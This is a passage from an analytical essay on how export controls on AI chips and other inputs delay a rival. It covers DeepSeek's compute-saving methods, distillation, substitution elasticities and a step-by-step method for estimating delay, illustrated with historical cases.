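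The slow links needed a different solution. V3's experts sit on different chips, so each token has to travel to its experts and back, and this traffic took about as long as the calculation. Doing one after the other would take about twice as long as doing both at once. DeepSeek wrote a schedule called DualPipe that comes close to full overlap by having each chip calculate on one batch of text while it exchanges data for another. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four servers, because links within a server were 3.2 times as fast as links between servers.

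DeepSeek's engineers made up for much of the speed lost to the chips' slower links through programming. They had to use some of each chip's processing units to handle the traffic, and the schedule could not increase the number of calculations a chip can perform.

### DeepSeek's disclosures in 2026

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek's next generation of models, which came in two sizes. The last row of the table applies the same rule of thumb to each model.

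| | V3 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Approximate calculations | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

Training V4-Flash took about a quarter fewer calculations than training V3. DeepSeek reports that the base version of V4-Flash, before post-training, still beat the base version of V3.2, a successor to V3, on most of the company's internal tests. V4-Flash used about a third as many parameters per token as V3 but trained on more than twice as much text, so data replaced some of the model's size. Better methods and better-filtered text also helped. The researcher Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues quote, argues that "most algorithmic progress is data progress".

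Despite its compute savings, DeepSeek used about three times as many calculations to train V4-Pro as it did to train V3. The company estimates that it trails the leading models by about three to six months on standard reasoning tests. This lag is not the same as the delay caused by export controls.

The evidence on Chinese hardware mostly concerns later stages than pre-training. DeepSeek tested a new method for overlapping calculation with data transfer on both Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascends, and found that models ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast. This doesn't show which chips trained V4. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training of V4 models on a cluster of Ascends, which updated all of their parameters. That is progress, since DeepSeek had earlier failed to complete a training run on Ascends, but post-training took only 0.2 percent of V3's chip-hours. Its share has probably grown since.

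*DeepSeek-V4* also gives a rule for how much link speed a cluster needs. For V4-Pro's expert traffic, each gigabyte per second of link speed supports about 6.1 trillion calculations per second, and links faster than that bring diminishing returns. By that rule, a Huawei 910C needs about 120 gigabytes per second, and it has 400 in a CloudMatrix. A cluster of weaker chips therefore need not lose much time to expert traffic with a model of this design.

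### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Suppose a model learns mathematics by trial and error, and only one in a hundred of its early attempts is correct. It has to write a hundred solutions to get one useful example. A student trained on the teacher's correct solutions skips most of that work because every solution it receives is useful.

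V3 learned some of its reasoning in this way from one of DeepSeek's own R1 models, and the cost table above does not include training that R1 model. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then used them to teach a single model. The student wrote its own answers, and training pushed its probabilities for each next token toward those of its teachers.

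A developer that owns the teacher can see all of those probabilities. One that uses a rival's model over the internet usually sees only the finished text, which carries less information per answer. The rival can also close accounts, limit how much each customer requests or hide the model's reasoning steps. A leader can therefore partly block the use of distillation to get around a chip shortage, much as the countries that make memory chips can tighten their controls on them.

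Distillation also can't start until the leader gives someone access to the teacher. Further training can later make the student better than the teacher, but that takes additional compute. So distillation is most useful for matching a model that already exists. A student smaller than the teacher also takes less compute to serve, but distillation doesn't replace the experiments that lead to a new method.

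### Measuring how well researchers replace compute

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra researchers can make up for missing experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They used 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and looked at how much more compute per employee the companies bought as wages rose relative to the price of compute.

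The calculation gave opposite answers depending on how research compute was measured. Measuring it by the number of calculations it could perform gave an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 2.6, so researchers and compute replaced each other easily. Measuring it by the number of experiments it could run at the size of the company's current models gave −0.1. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and compute are needed in fixed proportions.

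An invented example shows how the same history can support both conclusions. Over some years, wages double, the price of a calculation falls to a tenth of what it was, and the largest models come to need 100 times as much compute to train. A company responds by giving each researcher 100 times as much compute.

- **Counting calculations:** Compute has become 20 times cheaper relative to wages, and the company uses 100 times as much of it per researcher. That is a strong response, with a σ of about 1.5.
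- **Counting full-size experiments:** Each experiment now takes 100 times as many calculations at a tenth of the price, so it costs 10 times as much, or 5 times as much relative to wages. Each researcher still runs the same number of them. The company has not responded to the price at all, so σ is zero.

The first version is closer to the truth if researchers can keep learning from small experiments as models grow, and the second is closer if they have to test ideas near full size.

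The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments, so they warn that the second estimate could be "badly wrong". The ratio comes from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year that implies nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs. The two figures may rest on different definitions of research. A wrong ratio would change the estimate of σ only if the true ratio varied over the decade.

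The first estimate also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. The estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated that price another way. They describe the result as qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 means that no amount of labor can fully make up for a deep enough cut in compute.

The next table shows how much this matters to a developer that loses nine tenths of its research compute. It uses the elasticity formula and assumes that labor and compute have equal weight.

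| σ | Research effort with the same staff | Research effort with three times the staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 46% of normal | 117% of normal |
| 0.89 | 29% | 46% |
| 0 | 10% | 10% |

The bottom row applies only if the developer still wants to build models as large as before. If it builds models a tenth of the size, it can run as many experiments on them as it used to run on the larger models. The estimates come from companies whose compute was growing quickly, and a sudden loss of compute could have different effects.

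Cunningham and colleagues, whose team includes Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive. They would like AI companies to give research teams random amounts of labor and compute and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) likewise leaves limits on experimental compute to future research.

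#### The price of a speedup

There is one direct estimate of what it costs to replace compute with labor, but it comes from a very small-scale project. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set standard in the shortest time. They have made training 33 times as fast through 82 successive improvements. METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, estimated that each 1 percent gain took about 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, according to The Decoder.

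A 33-fold speedup equals about 350 successive gains of 1 percent. At METR's rate, these would have taken 5,600 hours, or less than three years of work for one person, though METR stresses that the estimate is very uncertain. The volunteers spent most of their time on ideas that failed, but each test took little compute because the model is small. At the scale of V4-Pro, every failed idea that needs a large test run also takes time on scarce chips.

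#### AI researchers also need chips

Research labor is beginning to depend on compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding tools for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. AI systems that write code or plan experiments need chips to run, so the more of this work AI does, the less a country with many engineers and few chips can make up for the shortage by hiring.

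Cunningham and colleagues examine whether such tools could make AI progress speed itself up, which would turn a small lead into a large one. They measure capabilities with an index on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. They roughly calculate that each point would have to raise research productivity by 15 percent for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or staff. They put the actual gain since early 2025 at about 9 percent. That estimate relies on Anthropic engineers' reports of a fourfold gain from using Claude, which they think is very likely too high, but they also expect the effect to grow.

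### How fast compute requirements fall

As methods improve, developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of performance. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate by placing 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on it and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They described a model's capability C with a simple formula:

C = k·ln(F) + b

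F is the number of calculations used in training, k is the gain from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. k was estimated by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. The improvement that compute did not explain was then attributed to b.

The central estimate of k is 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But the full range for this factor runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which was estimated from only three families of four models each. Two of the families imply a factor of 4 or 5 a year, and the third implies 20.

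Cunningham and colleagues list several other estimates. The table shows what each would mean for a developer that can use only a tenth of the compute used for an existing model. The waiting time is ln(10) divided by the natural logarithm of the yearly factor.

| What the estimate covers | Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Wait to match the model with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
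| Pre-training, small models | 1.5 | 5.7 years |
| Pre-training, largest models | 2.5 | 2.5 years |
| Pre-training, all sizes together | 3 | 2.1 years |
| All stages of training | 3.5 | 1.8 years |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6 | 1.3 years |
| All stages of training, a later estimate | 10 | 1 year |
| Ho and colleagues, full range | 1 to 50 | from 7 months to never |

Even without the full range in the last row, the wait varies almost sixfold. If the developer's compute doubled every year, the central estimate would fall from 15 months to 11.

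These waits are for reaching a fixed target, such as a model with some dangerous ability. In a race, the leader keeps improving while the rival tries to catch up. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, a tenfold difference in training compute corresponds to 0.39 units, while the leading models improve by 0.55 units a year. So if two developers use the same methods and their compute grows at the same rate, the one with a tenth of the compute stays about 8 months behind. Estimates from the three families of models range from 6 to 10 months.

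This helps explain how a developer with much less compute can be only a short time behind in performance. On the same scale, the lag of three to six months that DeepSeek reports would correspond to using between a half and a fifth of the leaders' training compute. The comparison is rough because k comes from older models that did not reason at length before answering.

A developer whose compute stopped growing would fall about five and a half months further behind the leaders each year. Better methods would still improve its models by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half the leaders' rate.

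Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of the calculation because the compute used for a student model does not include the compute that went into its teacher. A student model can therefore beat these estimates without a better training method.

### Whether the savings depend on having chips

There are good reasons to doubt that a developer with few chips benefits from new methods as fast as everyone else, but all of these waits are based on that assumption.

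Finding new methods takes compute, as the large share of it spent on experiments suggests. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, research inputs and algorithmic efficiency both roughly tripled each year, which implies that efficiency grows in proportion to the inputs. Suppose compute makes up two thirds of a company's research costs and stops growing, while its staff still triples every year. Its research inputs, weighted by cost, then grow by a factor of only about 1.4 a year, and in the long run its efficiency grows at the same rate. Making up for a tenfold shortage of training compute would then take more than six years. The calculation treats σ as close to 1, and the delay would be longer if σ were near zero. It also assumes that the company learns nothing from others, which is too pessimistic while many developers publish their methods.

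Some methods may also help only in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that pre-training efficiency grew by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test for such a difference and assumed there was none.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with two formulas for capability, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. In the usual formula, capability is A·T, so better methods raise every developer's capability by the same proportion. In an extreme alternative, it is min(A, T)·T, so better methods stop helping once a developer lacks the compute to use them. Suppose one developer has a T of 10, another has a T of 2, and A rises from 2 to 10 for both. Under the usual formula, both become five times as capable. Under the alternative,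 the larger developer's capability rises from 20 to 100, while the smaller one's stays at 4.

They also reply that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because those developers expected ever more compute. A developer that expected a lasting shortage would look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university researchers already do to some extent. Hicks expected invention in general to respond to shortages this way. DeepSeek's work on slow links fits this, but the company also tripled its training compute from V3 to V4-Pro, so its record doesn't show how far a developer could get with fixed compute.

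Even when a method works at every scale, it also helps the side with more chips. DeepSeek published its methods, and an American company can use them on a larger cluster. If both sides halve the compute they need, the side with fewer chips reaches any fixed target sooner but stays 8 months behind. Only savings that the leader cannot use or doesn't need will shorten the lag. For example, a training schedule that hides delays from slow links between chips is less useful to a company with fast links, so it probably did help DeepSeek catch up.

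### Serving many users

A developer trains a model once but needs compute for every answer the model generates. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that when DeepSeek served its V3 and R1 models, each H800 GPU used to generate answers produced an average of 1,850 tokens per second, or about 160 million a day.

At that rate, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 could generate about 330 billion tokens a day. If each user needed 10,000 tokens of answers a day, the cluster could serve about 33 million people. Serving 300 million people would take around 19,000 chips, running all year rather than for the 57 days that training took. These estimates leave out the chips that process users' prompts and any spare capacity for busy hours. An AI agent working through long tasks might generate a million tokens a day. If each user ran one, the original cluster could serve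 only about 330,000 people.

Better design also reduces the memory and computation needed to run a model. As a model generates text, it stores intermediate results for the text so far, called the key-value cache, in fast memory, which is the input Chinese chipmakers lack most. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs only 10 percent as much memory for this cache as V3.2 did, and 27 percent as many calculations for each new token. If cache memory limits the service, the same chips can handle up to ten times as many conversations of this length. The savings are smaller for short conversations, and the model's parameters still take up memory however few people use it.

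## Making a delay estimate that allows for substitution

The rival needed the denied input in all five cases, but the cases differed in how much of the input it already had, what else it could use, and how long the supply stayed cut off.

| Case | Stock in hand | Poorer grades or other types | Ramp-up | Willingness to pay | Persistence of denial | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet uranium, 1945–1949 | 200 to 300 tons of captured material | Ore with as little as 0.1 percent uranium | One to two years in Saxony, over five in Central Asia | Almost unlimited, with forced labor | Lasting for Congolese ore, but other deposits stayed open | Bomb almost four years before the CIA's most probable date |
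| German ball bearings, 1943–1944 | Substantial | Plain bearings | Months | Top priority for labor and materials | Four-month pause after the second raid | No clear effect on arms output |
| German aviation fuel, 1944–1945 | About three months' use | Almost none for piston engines | Days for repairs, but new plants never finished | Top priority, up to 350,000 workers | Repeated raids | Output down 97 percent in five months, aircraft and tanks idle |
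| Russian gas, 2022–2023 | Storage filled before winter | Other countries' gas, oil | Hours for some boilers, up to a year for some ovens | High, with state subsidies | Lasting for Russian gas, but other sellers stayed open | GDP loss of perhaps 1 to 3 percent |
| AI chips in China, since 2022 | 2.9 million dies, 13 million memory stacks | Weaker chips, slower memory | Years for Chinese memory | High, with memory at several times the usual price | Repeatedly tightened, with leaks | Huawei's 2026 output about 4 percent of Nvidia's |

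The effect of the attack on German fuel came closest to a forecast that assumes a fixed limit. Germany's reserve was small, its piston engines could burn almost no other fuel, and the replacement plants could not be ready before the war ended. The controls on high-bandwidth memory have held partly for a similar reason, since Huawei is using up its stock before Chinese factories can replace it.

Denial worked best when the rival had few other sources and its stock ran out before a replacement was ready. Keeping up the denial was not enough by itself, since the Soviet Union found uranium outside the Congo and Germany found gas outside Russia. Willingness to pay does not explain which denials held, because every rival in the table paid heavily. Five cases, two of them from the same war economy, are too few to show how much weight each factor deserves, but they suggest which factors to measure.

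### 1. State the goal and the date without denial

The goal has to be specific enough for an outsider to tell when the rival has reached it. A first bomb and an arsenal of fifty require very different amounts of uranium, so each needs its own delay estimate.

In an invented example, a goal needs 100 units of some input and the rival gets 25 a year, so it would finish in 4 years. Denial cuts its supply to 5 a year. A forecaster who treats those 5 units as a fixed limit divides 100 by 5, gets 20 years and reports a 16-year delay.

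The estimate that the rival would take 4 years without denial also needs checking. If the rival already had 15 units in storage, it would have needed only 85 more and finished in 3.4 years. If it was also about to adopt a design that needs 80 units instead of 100, it would have finished in 2.6 years. In this example, the rival built up the stock and changed the design only because it feared denial, so the estimate without denial stays at 4 years.

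Estimates of what CoCom achieved show how easily forecasters lose sight of this date. CoCom was the informal group through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted sales of military technology to the Soviet bloc. It began in 1949 and disbanded in 1994. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of its lessons for today's controls on China, reports two American estimates:

- In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Defense Department's export control effort, estimated that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of about two to five years.
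- The Defense Department later calculated that Soviet acquisitions of Western technology had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s.

Merton reports in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* that in 1986 the CIA estimated the Soviet semiconductor industry was eight to nine years behind. The agency judged that export controls were only "possibly" a factor and blamed Soviet production and management more.

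The two estimates for the mid-1980s differ on the size of the gap, though they may cover somewhat different technologies. As with Chinese chips, the size of the gap doesn't show how much delay the controls caused, because nobody knows how far behind Soviet industry would have been without them. A National Academies panel that reviewed the American control system found its effectiveness uncertain and reliable data scarce.

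### 2. Separate the stock from the yearly flow

A stock can be used only once. In the example, the 15 units in stock and the remaining 5 a year let the rival work at its normal pace for nine months, during which an outsider would see no effect. The rival uses 20 units in the first year. An observer who mistook this for its yearly supply would expect it to finish in 5 years, but with only the stock and the 5 units a year, it would need 17.

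Slow or uncoordinated denial lets the rival add to its stock. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes how Washington announced its recent controls before its partners did, which gave Chinese firms time to stockpile chips, lithography machines and chemicals. In the example, the rival can acquire its 15 units with about seven months' warning if sellers double their deliveries.

A delay estimate needs a separate forecast of the flow, because the flow rarely stays constant. CoCom let its members request exceptions, and the number reached thousands a year during the détente of the 1970s. One sale also encouraged another. Toshiba Machine refused to sell the Soviets advanced milling machines until it learned that French firms were selling similar equipment. The Soviets used the Japanese machines to make quieter submarine propellers.

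If leaks of this kind raise the rival's supply by 2 units a year, from 5 to 7 to 9 and so on, the 17 years fall to 7.4. But if the denying states stop all deliveries after two years, the rival has only 27 units, including its stock, and cannot finish without another source.

### 3. List the ways around

The forecaster should list the rival's ways around the control, including ways to reach its goal without the controlled product, and estimate each one's capacity in quality-adjusted units, cost and ramp-up time. Dallas, in *Rethinking Export Controls*, warns that officials often measure a chokepoint by their own firms' market share. A high share gives them little power over a rival that can redesign its product or pursue the same strategic aim another way. Dallas calls such cases "mirage" chokepoints.

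In the example, the rival has two ways to get around the denial besides using its stock. It can redesign its equipment so that the goal takes 80 units instead of 100, and it can develop a poorer source that takes five years to reach full output. The figures for the poorer source already allow for its lower quality.

| Year | Remaining supply | Poorer source | Total so far, including the stock of 15 |
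|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 28 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 41 |
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 61 |
| 5 | 5 | 22 | 88 |

From year five the poorer source gives 22 units a year. The rival has 61 units after four years and needs 19 more, so it finishes in about 4.7 years. Denial has delayed it by 0.7 years instead of 16.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter:

| Assumption | Years to goal |
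|---|---|
| Everything works as listed | 4.7 |
| No stock | 5.3 |
| No thrift, so the goal still takes 100 units | 5.4 |
| Poorer source starts a year late | 5.5 |
| Poorer source fails | 13 |
| Poorer source gives 22 units from the first year | 2.4 |

The poorer source matters far more than the stock or the redesign. With that source alone, the rival would reach the goal in 6 years, while the stock and the redesign together would take 13. A forecaster with limited time should therefore spend most of it on the poorer source, especially on whether it will work. Its timing matters less, since a one-year delay in the source would set the rival back about ten months.

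The last row shows the opposite mistake from assuming a fixed limit. Someone who counts a mine or factory's full reported capacity of 22 units a year from the start would conclude that the rival finishes sooner with denial than without it.

Capacity outside the rival's borders can also grow. European manufacturers gained strength after American law tightened controls on satellite exports in 1999. The American share of the commercial satellite market fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005. Merton blames the controls for the decline, though part of it may have come before 1999. If similar suppliers are likely to expand, their current output is too low a figure to use for the later years of an estimate.

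A substitute's cost is harder to use in the estimate than its capacity. A government that badly wants a weapon may pay almost any price, so a high cost alone seldom rules out a substitute. Listing what the money has to buy, such as engineers, electricity and machine tools, is more useful because those may be scarce too.

### 4. Find the shared bottleneck

The estimate of 4.7 years assumes that the rival can redesign its equipment and develop the poorer source at the same time. If both jobs need the same engineers, it can't do both on schedule. It can either skip the redesign and finish in 5.4 years, or do the redesign first, start on the poorer source a year late and finish in 5.5 years.

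This double counting is easy to miss because each workaround may be realistic on its own. To catch it, the forecaster can list the scarce resources each workaround needs, such as engineers, electricity or memory, and check that the total demand for each resource does not exceed what the rival has. Double counting can also occur across forecasts, when analysts of different industries each assume that their own industry will buy the same foreign supplier's spare output.

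A second bottleneck may come later in production. Suppose the rival's processing plant can handle 25 units of the normal grade a year, but the poorer material takes twice as long per unit. From the fourth year on, the plant can process only 5 normal units and 10 poorer ones a year, however much the mines deliver. Reaching the goal then takes 5.6 years. Doubling the output of the poorer source would save only about four months.

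If the second bottleneck is tight enough, denial causes no delay. A rival that can use only 10 units a year needs 8 years to use the 80 units the thrifty design requires, with or without denial, because its stock and two sources always provide at least 10 units a year. Attributing all 8 years to the denied input would greatly overstate the policy's success.

Soviet industry under CoCom often made poor use of the foreign technology it obtained. Merton cites a 1975 survey on what became of 4,000 photocopiers that Xerox had sold to the Soviet Union. Years after the sale, many stood unused, while 85 percent of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand on tracing paper. *Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes this to production quotas, which managers risked missing if they stopped to install new technology. The study argues that Chinese firms absorb foreign technology much better. If so,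 access to a machine or a chip is worth more to China than it was to the Soviet Union, and a delay estimate taken from the Cold War would misjudge the effect of denying that access.

### 5. Set a range for σ

A forecaster can't list every way to work around a denied input, and rarely knows in advance how much of it a redesign will save. An elasticity of substitution can account for these unknowns. Economists usually estimate one from an episode in which supplies or prices changed for reasons unrelated to the input's users.

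The earthquake and tsunami that struck Japan in March 2011 disrupted the supply of Japanese parts to factories in the United States. Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2015) studied these factories in *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*. At the American affiliates of Japanese companies, output fell about as much as imports did, with no lag. The estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) for these firms was 0.2 between different materials and 0.03 between materials and a combination of labor and capital. Other firms that used Japanese inputs were more flexible, with an estimated σ of 0.42 to 0.62 between materials.

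Estimates from India are very different. Peter and Ruane (2026), in *Intermediate Input Substitutability*, used the permanent tariff cuts of the early 1990s to estimate how easily Indian factories replaced one kind of material with another. Their long-run estimate of σ is well above 1 (4.3 in an earlier version of the study). They found much lower values over shorter periods and for temporary price changes.

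The estimate depends heavily on which of these numbers is used. If the denied input falls to a fifth of its normal supply, as in the example, the elasticity formula gives 16.8 years at σ = 0.2, 12 years at σ = 0.5 and 7.1 years at σ = 4.3. These figures assume equal weights and no stock, extra effort or listed workarounds.

Both studies can be right, because they measured different adjustments. Japanese manufacturing was back to its trend by July 2011, and few companies would redesign a product to get through four months of shortage. The affiliates also bought most of their imports from within their own corporate groups, so many of the missing parts may have had no other maker. Boehm and colleagues caution that an elasticity depends on the time horizon and the kind of shock. The Indian factories had years to adjust to a change they could expect to last. But the study sorted their materials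 into eight broad categories, and a high σ between categories is weak evidence of how easily a factory could replace one special alloy.

A forecaster could therefore use something like 0 to 0.2 for the first months and a much wider range, perhaps 0.2 to 2, for later years. Narrowing the later range requires evidence about the particular input.

#### The 2007 controls on exports to China

Export controls themselves seem the most obvious place to look for that evidence. In June 2007 the United States restricted sales to China of certain products with both civilian and military uses. A draft of the list had covered 77 product categories, but officials removed 18 of them in a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported the 59 controlled categories with firms that had imported only the 18 removed ones,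 before and after the rule.

Relative to the second group, the affected firms' imports of controlled products from the United States fell by 89.5 percent in value. Their imports of those products from all countries together fell by 55.4 percent. Other foreign suppliers therefore did not make up the loss, which is what many critics of the controls had expected them to do. (The two percentages have different bases, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the share that other countries replaced.)

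Yet the affected firms' sales fell by only 3.4 percent. This figure and the 55.4 percent cut in imports aren't enough to calculate σ, because the result also depends on the controlled products' share of the firms' costs. If the firms imported their whole supply of these products, the formula gives a σ of about 0.25 for a cost share of 1 percent and about 1.75 for a share of 5 percent. The same fall in sales could therefore mean that the products were hard to replace but unimportant, or that they were important but fairly easy to replace. Chinese suppliers may also have replaced some of the imports, in which case the true cut in supply was smaller than 55.4 percent and both values of σ are wrong.

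The result may also not apply to controls that officials choose less carefully. One criterion in the review was whether China could get the item from other countries, so the final list probably contained an unusual number of products that were hard to buy elsewhere. The evidence on other suppliers is also less firm than the headline number suggests. When Liu and colleagues used a different method on a smaller sample, the fall in imports from countries other than the United States was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

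More recent controls had a different effect on other suppliers. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) examined four rounds of American controls on semiconductor products between 2020 and 2023. American exports of chips to China fell by 21 percent, while exports of chipmaking equipment from the other economies in the study rose by 66.2 percent, or about $11.45 billion a year. The European Union's equipment exports rose most, by 139 percent, but Taiwan's fell.

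That increase is weaker evidence of substitution than it looks, because the study found no significant fall in American equipment exports for the other countries to replace. Chinese firms may have been buying ahead of controls they expected later, in which case part of the increase is a stockpile they can use only once. The timing is more useful to a forecaster. The increase became visible after about eight months, which is a reasonable first guess at how long other suppliers need to increase production when they already make the product.

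CoCom is also a poor source of elasticities because Soviet output depended on more than access to Western equipment. James Noren, a CIA economist whom Merton quotes, wrote that the Soviet Union usually found substitutes inside its own bloc, which suggests a fairly high σ. But Soviet semiconductor output stayed low, in large part because factories made poor use of the equipment they had. An analyst who calculated σ from that output would get a low value and attribute it to missing Western equipment.

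#### Dividing the work between σ and the list

An elasticity and a list of workarounds often cover some of the same adjustments. The Indian estimate, for instance, already includes every switch between materials that factories made over several years. A forecaster who takes σ from such a study and also lists switching materials as a workaround counts that adjustment twice.

In the example, the stock and the poorer source are already listed as units of the denied input, so σ should cover only the thrift. Over the 4.7 years the rival gets 80 units, compared with about 118 at the normal rate, so its supply X is 0.68 of normal. Its output Y is 0.85 of normal, since it completes in 4.7 years what would usually take 4. Under the formula with equal weights, the rival needs 6 percent more of everything else to reach that output at σ = 1, and 13 percent more at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.2, no increase in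 the other inputs is enough. A forecaster who thinks σ is that low should assume less thrift, which moves the estimated completion time from 4.7 years toward 5.4.

### 6. Compute a distribution of dates

A single date doesn't show the most important fact about the example, which is how badly the rival fares if the poorer source fails. Suppose the forecaster gives the source a 50 percent chance of starting on time, a 30 percent chance of starting a year late and a 20 percent chance of failing, and gives the redesign a 70 percent chance of working. Suppose also that the two are independent. There are six possible outcomes.

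| Poorer source | Redesign | Chance | Years to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | Works | 35% | 4.7 |
| On time | Fails | 15% | 5.4 |
| A year late | Works | 21% | 5.5 |
| A year late | Fails | 9% | 6.3 |
| Fails | Works | 14% | 13 |
| Fails | Fails | 6% | 17 |

The rival has an 80 percent chance of finishing within 6.3 years and a 20 percent chance of needing at least 13. The average is 7 years, but the rival almost certainly won't finish then, because 7 falls between the two ranges. Officials who want one number should get the median, about 5.5 years, along with the chance of a very long delay. For a government preparing for the rival's success, the earliest plausible date matters most.

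The chances are rarely independent. If the same shortage of engineers would ruin both the poorer source and the redesign, the chance of a 17-year wait rises from 6 to 20 percent. The forecaster should also vary the other assumptions, including the size of the stock, the leaks and the date without denial. If there are more than a few assumptions to vary, a computer can draw a random value for each, calculate the date and repeat this thousands of times.

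### 7. Check it against later stages of production

An analyst who counts mines or shipments can miss a source. Evidence from later stages of production, such as the electricity a plant uses or the chemicals it orders, reflects material from every source, including any the analyst missed.

In the example, the rival has 41 units by the end of the third year if the poorer source started on time, 33 if it started late and 30 if it failed. An analyst who can estimate the plant's total consumption to within 3 units could confirm that the source started on time, but could not tell a late start from a failure. A year later the totals are 61, 46 and 35, and an estimate of the same accuracy is enough to distinguish all three cases.

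Indirect evidence can also change the chances before any totals are available. Suppose the rival orders a chemical that it needs mainly to process the poorer material. The forecaster thinks there would be an 80 percent chance of seeing such an order if the source were on time, 40 percent if it were late and 10 percent if it were failing. Multiplying these by the earlier chances of 50, 30 and 20 percent gives 40, 12 and 2 percent, which add up to 54 percent. The chance that the source is on time therefore rises from 50 percent to 74 percent (40/54), and the chance that it is failing drops from 20 percent to about 4 percent (2/54).

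Such evidence is most valuable when it contradicts the estimate. If the plant seems to have used 60 units by the end of the third year, but the list allows for 41 at most, either the measurement is wrong or the list is missing a source. The forecaster should look for a missing source before dismissing the measurement. The American analysts failed to do this when Soviet orders for calcium implied more uranium than they thought existed.

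An order can still mislead, as the one for calcium might have, so the calculation allows for the possibility of an order even when the source is failing. Two reports of the same order count as one piece of evidence.

### 8. Revise, and allow for the rival's effort

The estimate needs revising whenever the denying states change their rules, a workaround misses its expected date or new evidence comes from the factories. Writing down each assumption makes this much easier. If a stockpile turns out to be twice as large as expected, the forecaster can recalculate the date instead of judging by feel whether the old one still holds.

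Denial may also change how hard the rival tries. After the 2007 controls, the affected Chinese firms increased their research and development spending by 49.1 percent relative to the comparison group, and their patent applications by 41.3 percent. They applied for more patents in other fields as well as in the controlled technologies. Their domestic suppliers increased only their patenting related to the controlled products. That patenting rose by 361 percent, but from such a low base that the increase was 0.07 patents per supplier a year.

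The rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant when Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm with a similar one. Their records of who supplied whom date from 2014, seven years after the rule, so some firms may have become suppliers because they had already innovated. Applying for a patent is also far from producing a working substitute, and it remains unclear from the study whether the innovation lasted or raised productivity.

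If a similar push made the poorer source in the example 1.5 times as large in every year, the rival would finish in 4.2 years instead of 4.7. This calculation, like those for the stock and the redesign, should count only effort that denial provoked.

Effort can also fall. The affected firms' capital declined by 5.7 percent relative to the comparison group, which left them with fewer resources. Researchers may lose contact with foreign colleagues, and a government may decide that the goal is no longer worth the cost. The forecaster should give these possibilities some weight instead of assuming that scarcity always makes people more inventive.

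Methods developed in response to a denial can remain in use after it ends, even when the input is hard to replace. When China restricted exports of rare earth elements in 2010, manufacturers elsewhere had few substitutes. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) found that the restrictions led to a surge of innovation worldwide. The industries that depended most on rare earths also increased their exports relative to other industries. In the study's model, the new technology offset the economic losses from the restrictions.

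In the 100-unit example, this could cancel the delay. Suppose the denial ends as soon as the rival reaches its goal, and the rival then starts a second project of the same size. Its supply returns to the normal 25 units a year, and it keeps the design that needs only 80 units, so the second project takes 3.2 years and the two together take 7.9 years. Without the denial, the rival would never have looked for that design, and the two projects would have taken 8 years.
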